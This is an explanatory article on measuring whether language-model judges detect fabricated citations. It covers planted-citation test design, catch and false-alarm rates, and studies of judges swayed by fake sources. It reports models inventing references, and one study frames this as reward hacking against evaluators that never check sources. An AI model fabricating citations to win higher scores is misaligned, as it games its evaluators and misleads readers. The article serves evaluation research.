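# Do language-model judges detect fabricated citations in arguments? The experiments and how catch rates are measured

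## What a language-model judge is, and what makes a citation fabricated

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A language-model judge is a language model used to assess a text, usually one that another model wrote. It returns a score, a preference or a ruling. Judges are useful because they can assess large sets of answers without human annotators, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and can give reasons for each verdict.

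The simplest arrangement is pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees a single text. Under the guide's sample prompt, the model acts as an expert evaluator and rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the number. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to one question and picks the better one. A debate extends this format over several turns, with two models arguing opposite sides of a question and the judge picking a winner from the transcript. The guide's scoring prompt covers accuracy but doesn't mention whether the sources in a response exist, so a judge can follow it fully without considering whether they do.

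Developers use these verdicts to compare models, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists grading against a rubric and feedback to students among the uses of pointwise scores. Developers also use the verdicts to train models through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward can come directly from a judge. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) writes this as r(x, y) = LM(x, y), where x is the instruction, y is the response, and the reward r is the number the judge returns.

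Such training penalises only what the judge checks. Naboulsi (2026) argues in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that an evaluator who does not look up references sees no difference between an invented source and a real one, and that looking them up takes enough resources that most training pipelines skip it. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model only on surface features of the citations in an answer. It preferred the output of models that had gone through post-training (the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) 86% of the time, and the preference was based on the number of citations. This result shows what a careless evaluator would reward. The study never changed the reward during training, so it does not show that real training rewards caused the fabrication, and Naboulsi does not claim that it does.

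### Existence errors and support errors

An existence error is a citation to a work that does not exist. Some of these citations are entirely invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects examples from American court filings, including one in which a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. Others attach a real person's name to an invented title. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies 100 fabricated citations from papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives the example of a 2023 work by "Nanda, N." on reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2. Neel Nanda, presumably the researcher meant, did write about that subject in 2023, but not under that title.

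A citation that combines details from two real works is also an existence error, because no real work matches the combination. One attorney in Liu and colleagues' collection cited a Pennsylvania case by name but gave the database number of a New York case.

A support error is a citation to a real work that does not say what the citing author claims. Another attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a genuine Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. Liu and colleagues found nothing in the decision on that question. A database match can show that a paper is real, as the librarian Tay explains in a guide to academic search tools, but someone has to read the paper to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

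Some citations are hard to classify because they have the wrong year, the wrong venue or a shortened author list. Naboulsi classifies a reference by the work it identifies, so a real work with the wrong year counts as real, but a real title with another work's authors counts as fabricated. Other researchers use different definitions, and the choice affects the results. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that verify citations, 139 of the 519 entries labelled as hallucinated in the public test set refer to works that a reader could find. Conferences that police references also differ. According to *HALLMARK*, the organisers of ICLR 2026 put non-existent documents and badly wrong bibliographic details in one class, while ACL 2026 made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them. Naboulsi's definition seems the right one for judging arguments, since a reader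 who follows a reference with a wrong year still finds the evidence.

### How many fabricated references reach print

Two audits from 2026 measured existence errors in published papers and preprints, and they agree much more on the trend than on the number of fabrications. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched bibliographic databases for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some genuine references always fail to match, so they took the failure rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds working papers in law and the social sciences. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives in 2025. Maxim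 Topaz and colleagues, in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, counted individual fabricated references rather than estimating an excess. They found 4,046 in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), and the share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years of the archive's open-access portion. Part of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper doesn't have. This left out 23% of references, as HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026)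 notes. The team also estimated how many of its flags were correct (91%) but not how many fabrications it missed, so its count seems closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Both audits found that the steep rise began in mid-2024. Neither measures support errors, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem.

### Why the text alone rarely settles it

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model without a search tool assembles references from author names, title words and venues that tend to occur together in a field, rather than looking them up. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) examines one such reference. When asked for papers on a marketing technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned a 2010 article with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, but Niimi traced some of the authors'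 names, the opening of the title and the journal to different genuine publications.

Such a reference has few outward flaws, because the model has learned the form of references well. The fabrications in the Topaz audit fitted the paper's narrow topic, followed the correct format, credited real researchers and had plausible dates. A judge could catch exceptions by reading alone, such as a reference in Ansari's set whose author is "Firstname Lastname", but it needs information from outside the text to catch the rest.

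A judge with a retrieval tool, meaning a web search or database lookup it can call before answering, can look that information up. A judge without one can only compare the reference with what it retains from training, which is uneven. Niimi had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references on twenty computer-science topics and checked each by hand. Among the 81 that corresponded to real papers, the accuracy of the details rose with the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and the model reproduced records nearly word for word only beyond roughly 1,200, a count most papers never come near. These thresholds do not carry over directly to a judge, because the sample is small and covers one model, and because recalling a reference is harder than recognising one. But a judge's memory is probably also more accurate for highly cited papers.

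An argument might cite a famous paper, a genuine paper that only a dozen people have cited, and a well-made fake. A judge working from memory can confirm the famous paper but recalls nothing definite about the other two, though the fake's authors and subject may be vaguely familiar. It will wrongly flag the obscure paper if it flags everything it can't confirm, and it will miss the fake if it accepts everything that looks right.

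The problem is worse for recent work. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, so it doesn't include papers from 2025, even those that are now widely cited. A judge built on that model may be unable to tell a genuine new paper from a fabricated one, so researchers have to design their experiments around this. Naboulsi limited the genuine works in one question set to those published before 2023, so that every model tested could have seen them, and then had to replace 45 court opinions from later years that had been included by mistake.

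Comparisons with and without search support the same conclusion. In *CiteCheck* (2026), where models classified references as genuine or hallucinated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.7 from memory and 81.2 with web search on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which covers American case law, no model without tools scored above 7 out of 100 at producing the right authority, but the same models did far better at assessing a citation they were given. They may have relied partly on whether the citation looked plausible, as a good fake would.

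How well a model remembers citations also depends on the body of texts and on how new the model is. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions on Thai law and checked each section they cited from memory against the statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. A statute book is a closed, numbered collection far smaller than the scientific literature, and the test didn't measure whether models would notice invented sections in someone else's text. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that every current model is as unreliable from memory as GPT-4.1 was.

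A failed search also doesn't prove that a citation is fabricated. The audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini with web search to recheck 75 references that its own database check had classed as hallucinated. The model identified eight as real.

### Three questions about one planted citation

Suppose a model has written a short argument for starting the school day later, in which it claims that exam results improve. Experimenters then support that claim by citing a paper they have made up, "Halvorsen and Reyes (2019)". A false reference inserted by experimenters is called a planted citation, and they know it is false because they made it up. They can now ask the same judge three different questions.

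Researchers might give the judge a whole argument containing a fabricated citation, ask it to score the argument's quality out of ten and explain the score, and then read the explanation for any sign that the judge doubts the citation. If the judge flags it, this is unprompted detection, because the instructions didn't mention citations. The judge's catch rate is the share of fabricated citations it flags over many such trials.

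Researchers can also take the reference out of the argument and ask the model whether the paper exists, which is called prompted verification. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* uses a typical prompt, in which the model must look for the exact title and authors and answer "real", "plausible but unverifiable" or "fabricated". This question directs the model to the one detail that matters and hints that something may be wrong with it. A judge could answer correctly here and still fail to mention the same reference when scoring the argument, so a catch rate from prompted verification is little evidence of what the judge does in ordinary use. Papers do not always distinguish prompted verification from judging. Naboulsi uses the word "judge" for a model with web search that checks citations the databases could not confirm and never scores an answer.

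The third experiment measures how the planted citation affects the verdict, regardless of the judge's opinion of the citation. The experimenters submit the argument twice, once with the citation and once without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. The difference is the verdict shift. If the argument scores six without the citation and eight with it, the citation has raised the score by two points. In a pairwise comparison or a debate, the equivalent is a change in which side wins.

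Verdict shift can reveal an effect that the judge's explanation doesn't mention, and it is the only available measure when the judge gives no explanation. A scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requires a single whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation, so any doubt about Halvorsen and Reyes could show only as a lower score. But the score alone is hard to interpret. If it stays at six, the judge may have ignored the reference, or it may have given credit for citing a source and deducted the same amount because the source looked dubious. A fall from six to five doesn't establish that the judge recognised a fake either, because a genuine but obscure reference in the same place might have lowered the score as much.

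## How a planted-citation test is built and scored

A planted-citation test begins with a host text, the argument, paper or brief that will carry the fake. The experimenters need to know that every other reference in it is genuine. If they overlook a fabrication and the judge finds it, they will score a correct answer as a false alarm. Liu and colleagues therefore used 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs in American federal appeals courts, dated 2012 to 2021, when lawyers were unlikely to be using language models.

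Even these excerpts contained errors. The team reviewed the apparent false alarms of OpenAI's GPT-5, found more than ten slips by the original lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and corrected the answer key. The correction probably favours GPT-5 slightly, since a citation still counts as genuine if only another model flagged the slip in it. A judge may also have read an old text in training and may remember the reference that the experimenters replaced. Arguments written by models are closer to what judges usually assess, but they can already contain fabrications, so someone has to check every reference before planting a fake one.

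### Making the fake

A fake citation can describe an invented paper or a real one with a single detail changed, and *CiteCheck* uses both. Its "major" corruptions change the title, authors, year and identifier together, so no such paper exists, while its "minor" ones keep the title mostly intact and alter a field such as the year or venue. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) make false titles by swapping one technical term for a related one, paraphrasing the whole title, or having a model invent a new title on the same topic. They also label a citation of a real paper as fake if its venue or identifier is wrong, so a single catch rate for their whole set combines invented papers with real papers cited incorrectly.

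The difficulty of the fakes can affect the catch rate more than the choice of judge does. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, planted support errors in American court opinions and gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited source. When Verma replaced the citation with one from an unrelated case, the models caught between 95% and nearly 100% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught between 37% and 61%.

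Next, the experimenters have to confirm that the fake matches no real work. Liu and colleagues guaranteed this for their non-existent cases by attaching random numbers to invented series of law reports, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". But a judge that can distinguish real series names from invented ones can detect the fake without looking anything up.

Naboulsi needed a check that works for ordinary titles, because one part of his question set covers works that must not exist. He searched four databases for each candidate title and rejected it if any title he found was within about three single-character edits of it. He then used SPECTER, a model that gives similar papers similar lists of numbers, to compare each remaining candidate with its top five search results, and rejected any candidate with a similarity of 0.85 or more. In a trial, this second step rejected all 30 near-duplicates,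 but also three of six pairs of papers that were related but different.

A strict filter protects the answer key, because planting a real paper by accident corrupts the score, while discarding a good fake does little harm. But it also discards the fakes that most resemble real papers, and models often produce that kind of fabrication, like the GPT-4.1 reference that Niimi traced to pieces of several genuine publications. A very strict filter may therefore make the test easier than the real task.

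The edit can also go wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on medical notes from which they had deleted a fact. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed a check by a panel of models. In most of the others, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A planted-citation test has the same problem if the original reference survives elsewhere in the text, so experimenters have to replace every mention of it. Human readers can check the result. Verma asked three legal analysts to label 23 citations from each of two collections without seeing the intended answers, and they agreed with the answer key 88% of the time on court opinions and 84% on briefs. Because the key is that uncertain, small differences between judges' scores are weak evidence that one judge is better than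 another.

### Control copies and decoys

The judge should also assess versions of the text without the fake citation. In the school-day argument, one control leaves out Halvorsen and Reyes, and the difference between the verdicts with and without it is the verdict shift. Another control replaces the fake with a real but little-known paper on the same subject. If the judge treats the real paper and the fake alike, it has not detected the fabrication.

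Fox and colleagues call the unaltered copy a clean twin, and their results show that comparing a note with its twin isn't enough to test a judge. Their best judge design scored the note with a missing fact below its twin in 63% of pairs, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. On single notes, the same design flagged 8.3% of those with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference within the noise. A judge can therefore respond slightly to an error while its single verdicts remain too unreliable to act on, and in ordinary use there is no twin to compare with.

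Genuine references also serve as decoys, which penalize a judge that relies on a shortcut. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges on citations to internet standards that a later document had replaced. The cited documents exist, so the study did not test fabrication, but the same design can be used for fabricated citations. For each faulty answer, they wrote three correct ones. One cited the new document, one cited the old document for a date when it was still in force, and one cited an older document that a newer one had updated without replacing. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation whatever the date in the question, so its catch rate alone would have looked excellent.

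A judge can take a shortcut by flagging any citation it doesn't recognise, so the decoys should include genuine papers about as obscure as the fake seems to be. In the dataset by Liu and colleagues, the altered and unaltered cases have the same distribution of citation counts, so a judge can't use fame to tell them apart. Another shortcut is to flag untidy formatting. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) counters this by labelling references as real when they differ from the official record only in abbreviated venues, authors' initials or a list of names cut short with "et al.". *CiteCheck* removes the topic as a clue by choosing at random which references to alter within each subfield of physics.

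### What the judge is told, and what it can look up

The instructions given to the model determine whether the test measures unprompted detection, prompted verification or something in between. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 real US Supreme Court cases, planted a false statement about each case's history in one side's argument, and had models write rulings. One prompt gave only the role and the task. Another added a judge's duties, including weighing arguments against the record. Neither mentioned that a statement was false.

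Changing a prompt's wording can also change how a model treats sound material. Xie and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in which models decided whether to accept a conference paper. In the control condition, most reviews were detailed and agreed with the real decision. The prompt that listed duties lowered the share of decisions that followed those reviews from 99% to 91%. Experimenters who compare two prompts therefore need to run the controls under both.

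If the judge has a retrieval tool, experimenters should log what it looks up. Xie and colleagues gave their models no documents in advance, only commands for listing, searching and reading files, so the log shows whether a model opened a document. With a planted citation, a log can distinguish a judge that never searched for the reference from one that searched, found nothing and accepted it anyway. The tool may also change during the study. Naboulsi noticed partway through data collection that his checker's web search had become worse at finding real works, which made the checker more likely to answer "fabricated", and he treats the rates from that period as upper bounds.

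Shah and colleagues compare their four judges with a simple lookup that uses no language model and flags whatever a database lists as replaced. Given a correct record of replacements, the judges each caught 47 or 48 of 48 faulty citations, and the lookup caught all 48. The judges' high catch rate came from the record, so tests that give a judge a citation database should also compare it with a lookup.

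### What counts as a flag

A judge's reply is easiest to score when the judge lists each reference it objects to and picks a reason from a fixed set. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge named the right document and gave the right reason. This rule made little difference on faulty answers but a large one on correct answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 had the texts of both documents and no record, it raised some objection to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, and none of those objections concerned whether the document was still in force. Counting any objection as a flag would have raised its false-alarm rate from zero to 40%. If the scoring program could not read a reply, the experimenters counted it as a miss on a faulty answer and a false alarm on a correct one.

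The fixed set of reasons can hide what a judge has noticed. In one condition of the same study, the judge received a record that wrongly listed replaced documents as in force, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23 of 24 citations to those documents without comment. Shah and colleagues then added a reason for cases where the record and the evidence disagree. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24, but the other three judges used it on three or fewer. The answer form for a planted-citation test should therefore include an option for "I could not confirm this source", scored separately from a claim that the source is fake.

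If the judge writes freely, someone has to interpret its remarks. Xie and colleagues put each ruling into one of four classes: it repeated the false statement as fact, corrected it, stated the truth without mentioning the error, or didn't address the matter. A second model suggested the class and had to quote the passage it relied on, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the ruling. Rulings repeated the planted error in only 2.9% of cases. The other 97.1% can't all be counted as catches, because a judge that leaves the matter out may not have detected the error. For the same reason, a judge that doesn't mention the fake Halvorsen and Reyes reference hasn't caught it, even if it gave the reference no weight.

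A lower score is the weakest kind of flag. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four judges to rate answers on five criteria, including correctness, and to give an overall verdict. They measured how much of the variation in the verdicts the five ratings explained. The unexplained part ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. These are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but this noise is another reason to compare scores repeatedly against controls.

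### The four rates

Once the experimenters have decided what a flag is, every reference in the test falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a planted citation that the judge flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a genuine reference that the judge flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it leaves alone. The usual measures follow from these counts:

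- catch rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

F1 is high only when precision and catch rate are both high. It does not count true negatives, which are the genuine references that a judge correctly does not flag.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a judge that flags every citation will catch every fabricated one. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a test on 100 confirmed fabrications from 53 papers at the NeurIPS conference, with no genuine references included. The test can establish how consistently the tool flags known fakes, which is the study's aim, but it cannot measure how often the tool flags genuine references.

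The problem also affects judges that read what they are given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares how a judge performs with no source to check answers against and with the wrong source. The wrong source raised its catch rate from 61% to 76%, but it also raised false positives on error-free answers by 69%, and some of the extra flags landed on real errors by chance. With the right source, the catch rate was 92% and false positives fell below the level with no source.

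Judges also differ in how readily they flag citations. In Verma's test of wrong page numbers in court opinions, GPT-4o had the highest catch rate, 61%, but wrongly flagged 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 37% but wrongly flagged 4%, so neither is simply the better detector. A prompt that told the models to verify support on the cited page raised both the catch rate and the rate of wrong flags.

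Fox and colleagues show how to check whether a judge with a higher catch rate is better at detecting errors or just flags more texts. They gave a judge medical texts in which physicians had marked the errors, then widened its instructions to cover completeness as well as accuracy. The catch rate rose from 88% to 97%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 53% to 73%. When they adjusted the threshold for a flag so that both versions had a false-alarm rate of 10%, the two caught the same share of errors. The new instructions had made the judge flag more texts without making it better at telling good texts from bad.

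### An invented example

Suppose experimenters write 20 arguments, each with one planted citation and three genuine references, and ask a judge to list any fabricated references. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Judge flags it | Judge leaves it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted citations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Genuine references | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The catch rate is 18/20, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 6/60, or 10%. The judge made 24 flags, and 18 are correct, so precision is 75%. F1 is about 0.82.

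Twenty fakes are not many, and a confidence interval shows how much that matters. The Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near 0 or 100%. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 catches out of 20, it runs from about 70% to 97%. For 6 false alarms out of 60, it runs from about 5% to 20%. Another judge that caught 16 of the 20 fakes might be just as good.

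The precision of 75% holds only for this test, in which the experimenters made one reference in four a fake. Now suppose the same judge reads ordinary papers in which 2 references in 100 are fabricated, close to the 1.91% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for SSRN. Among 1,000 references there are 20 fakes, and the judge catches 18. There are also 980 genuine references, and it wrongly flags 98 of them. Only 18 of its 116 flags are correct, so precision has fallen to about 16%, though the judge is no worse than before. In general, for a base rate b, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f,

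precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

At a base rate of 0.27%, the estimate for PubMed Central, the precision of the same judge would be about 2%.

Published tests contain a far higher share of fakes than the literature does. Liu and colleagues altered half of their brief excerpts and note that this rate is unrealistic. In *CiteCheck*, 64% of the references are corrupted in some way. Shi and colleagues use two sets. In one, 2,500 of 6,086 references are fake, and in the other, drawn from real manuscripts, 467 of 3,356 are. The invented judge would have a precision of 86% on the first set and 59% on the second. Precision and F1 can therefore be compared only between judges tested on the same set. The catch rate and false-alarm rate carry over to other texts as long as the fakes and genuine references there are about as hard to judge as those in the test.

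When few references are fake, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. To keep a precision of 75% where 2 references in 100 are fake, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of genuine references. Sixty genuine references are too few to establish a rate that low, because even if the judge had flagged none of them, the Wilson interval would extend to 6%. A test meant to predict precision in real use needs many more genuine references than fakes, usually hundreds.

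### Counting citations or counting arguments

The rates above count individual references. Some readers may care more about how often the judge objects to an argument that contains a fake. That rate can be misleading if any objection counts, because the judge may have objected to a genuine reference. Suppose each argument has ten genuine references, and the judge flags each of them with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. It will then flag at least one reference in about 65% of arguments that contain no fake (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

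If we add a planted citation to each argument, a judge that cannot recognise fakes will flag it with the same 10% probability, and will object to at least one citation in 69% of the arguments. A study that reported "the judge objected to a citation in 69% of the arguments with fabricated sources" would have measured almost nothing but false alarms, so an objection should count as a catch only if it names the planted reference.

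Judges don't quote precisely, so the test needs a separate rule for deciding whether an objection matches the planted reference. Liu and colleagues accept a match if the passage the judge returns contains the planted error or lies within it. This allows for harmless differences in length, but as written it would also credit a judge that returned the whole excerpt. Asking the judge to name a reference from a numbered list avoids this problem, but it also directs the judge's attention to the references.

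### Repeated runs and several fakes in one text

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so experimenters often run each item several times. Repeated runs measure how consistently the judge handles the same fakes, not how well it would catch others. If it misses a fake because the authors' names look familiar, it will probably miss it again on the next run. Suppose experimenters ran the invented test five times and the judge flagged planted citations in 90 of 100 answers. Treating those answers as 100 separate trials gives an interval of 83% to 94%, which is probably too narrow because the test still has only 20 fakes.

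The judges in Fox and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on a note 93% of the time across three runs. When the team counted each run as a separate note, two of the judge designs flagged faulty notes more often than clean ones by about three standard errors, which is normally strong evidence. When it used one majority verdict per note, the difference shrank to between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

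Several fakes in one argument cause the same difficulty. A judge that finds one may look harder at the rest, or it may mention one and stop. Either way the results within an argument are linked. A common approximation for n linked observations with an average correlation r between them is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the 20 invented fakes sat in five arguments of four each, with a correlation of 0.5 within an argument, each group of four would provide as much information as 1.6 independent fakes, and the whole test as much as eight. One remedy is to plant a single fake per argument. Another is to calculate intervals by repeatedly drawing whole arguments at random and recomputing the rate each time. Xie and colleagues resample court cases this way, and Fox and colleagues resample medical consultations.

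When experimenters compare two prompts on the same fakes, only the fakes that one prompt catches and the other misses help show which prompt is better. Shah and colleagues calculate that if all the changes go in the same direction, at least six items must change for a two-sided exact test to reach the 5% level. In a test with 20 fakes, an improvement from 15 catches to 18 with no catches lost doesn't reach that level, because only three results change.

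### Several judges on one item

Adding judges also adds less evidence than their number suggests, because judges tend to fail on the same items, especially when they are related models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges choose the better of two responses in more than a thousand pairs. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so by the formula above the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The team then tested whether one set of responses was better than another in two ways, treating either each vote or each pair of responses as an independent observation. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant only when each vote counted separately. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, which makes nine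 judges worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Neither study involved citations, so the figures for fabricated references may differ.

Experimenters still have to decide how to combine several verdicts. Accepting a flag from any judge raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, while requiring all judges to agree lowers both. Majority rules fall in between. The table shows the combined rates for three judges like the invented one, each with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, if their errors were fully independent.

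| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2 references in 100 are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge alone | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| Any of the three flags | 99.9% | 27.1% | 7% |
| At least two flag | 97.2% | 2.8% | 41% |
| All three flag | 72.9% | 0.1% | 94% |

The majority rule's apparent improvement on every measure depends on the judges making different mistakes. If all three always gave the same answer, every row would be the same as the first. Real judges share some mistakes but not all. In Kohli's main experiment, the majority of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Asking one judge repeatedly also helped little when Fox and colleagues tried it. Asking a yes-or-no judge eight times instead of once raised its catch rate for missing facts from 40% to 42% and left its false-alarm rate at 32%.

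A majority rule also lowers the catch rate when most judges miss most fakes, as may well happen in unprompted detection. Three independent judges that each catch 30% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of genuine references would catch only 22% by majority vote and wrongly flag 3%. If one flag were enough, they would catch 66% and wrongly flag 27%. Because the better rule depends on the judges and on how serious a false alarm is, Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing it on a small set of items with known answers before applying it to new ones. Experimenters who choose it after seeing the test results can pick whichever rule makes the panel look best.

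## Experiments that add fake references to an answer and watch the verdict

Researchers can test whether invented references influence a judge by giving it the same answer with and without a fake reference and measuring how the verdict changes. The judge's instructions don't mention sources. Nobody has to interpret what the judge wrote, so researchers can run the test on hundreds of answers.

Most of these experiments were designed to measure authority bias, a tendency to rate a text higher because it cites sources, whether or not they are real or relevant. Some researchers use the term for deference to any expert. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added a line to exam questions saying that a particular person endorsed a particular answer. When the endorsed answer to a medical question was wrong, the accuracy of one DeepSeek model fell by 2 percentage points if the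 endorser was a first-year student and by 36 points if the endorser was a board-certified physician. The effect of citations may differ in size, because a citation only supports an answer that is already there, while an endorsement gives the model an answer to copy.

### How often a fake citation changes the winner

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early study of fake citations, compared the biases of human and model judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues write in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) that the earlier study showed fabricated citations could make models' judgments less accurate. They adopted its three kinds of fake authority: book references, web addresses and quotations from famous people.

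Ye and colleagues took 150 questions, each with two answers, from datasets that developers use to train models on people's preferences. They had GPT-4-Turbo invent a source to suit an answer, then added it to that answer. In the paper's illustration, the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 cites page 143 of a made-up book on comparing decimals. Six judges chose the better answer with and without the fake source.

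The team also measured how often each judge chose the same winner when nothing had changed, to allow for variation between runs. In a separate test, it added an irrelevant remark to the instructions, such as "Assistant A loves eating pasta". The table shows how often each judge kept its original choice.

| Judge | Nothing changed | Fake citation added | Irrelevant remark added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
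| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 66.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 78.5% |

Fake citations clearly affected some judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its choice 24 percentage points more often than when it simply repeated the comparison, and GPT-4o 14 points more often. With 150 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about six points, so the gaps for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-Turbo could be due to chance.

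For four of the six judges, a remark about pasta changed the winner about as often as a fake citation did (last column), which makes it harder to attribute these changes to authority. The comparison is imperfect because the remark was in the instructions rather than the answer, and the team tested it on 439 pairs. Still, part of the effect probably comes from adding any text at all. Web addresses disrupted every judge less than books or quotations did, which Ye and colleagues attribute to web addresses being short and familiar.

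This measure also counts a change in either direction, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the judge accepted the citation as real. A judge that switches to the cited answer because the source looked authoritative gets the same score as one that switches away because the source looked dubious. An unchanged choice is as ambiguous as an unchanged score, since the judge may have marked the answer down for the fake citation but still preferred it because the other answer was much worse. Whether a citation changes the winner depends on how close the two answers were to begin with.

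### When references lower the score

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured whether adding references to a model's answers raised or lowered its score. The team tried to raise a small Llama model's score in this way on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of another model and the score is the share of wins. The judge was GPT-4o-mini.

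In one version, the team sorted the questions into 11 broad subjects and appended genuine references on each subject to the answers, though these did not always fit the particular answer. In the other, the team looked at how GPT-4 had answered each question, chose five to seven references to suit that answer, and distributed them through the Llama model's text. The score fell by 49% of its original value in the first version and 48% in the second, so a model that had won 10% of its comparisons would now win about 5%.

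The paper describes this as robustness to authority bias, but the references did affect the judge, because they lowered the score. In many cases GPT-4o-mini called them "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for marking the answer down. It was objecting to clutter, and the team had verified that the references were real.

The number of references and the judge's instructions seem the more likely reasons that references did harm here. Both judge prompts printed in the paper include a request for concise answers, and a judge can easily see a block of references as padding. But Feuer and colleagues didn't vary the prompt while keeping the references fixed, so this remains a guess. The references in the first version were real, while those in Ye's experiment were fake, but a judge without search can rarely tell, so this difference probably mattered little. Relevance doesn't seem to explain much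 either, because the general references and the tailored ones did almost the same harm.

The two studies may not conflict, because the judges in Ye's experiment would have changed their choices whether fake citations lost votes for an answer or gained them.

### True claims with false sources

Preferences between whole answers are partly a matter of taste. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) avoids this by using single claims with known truth values. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It pairs both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations, with about 55,000 prompts for each of the four combinations. The team also tested the claims without a citation.

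Each citation in this benchmark gives an author, a venue and a year, but no title. A model therefore has little chance of telling a real citation from a fabricated one, so the test mostly measures how a model reacts to citations in general.

Seven models responded to a balanced subset of about 15,000 prompts, and three of them responded to the full set. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then labelled each response as a hallucination or not. It received the correct answer and details of the source but couldn't look anything up. Two researchers annotated 1,500 responses as a check and agreed with each other on 90.7%.

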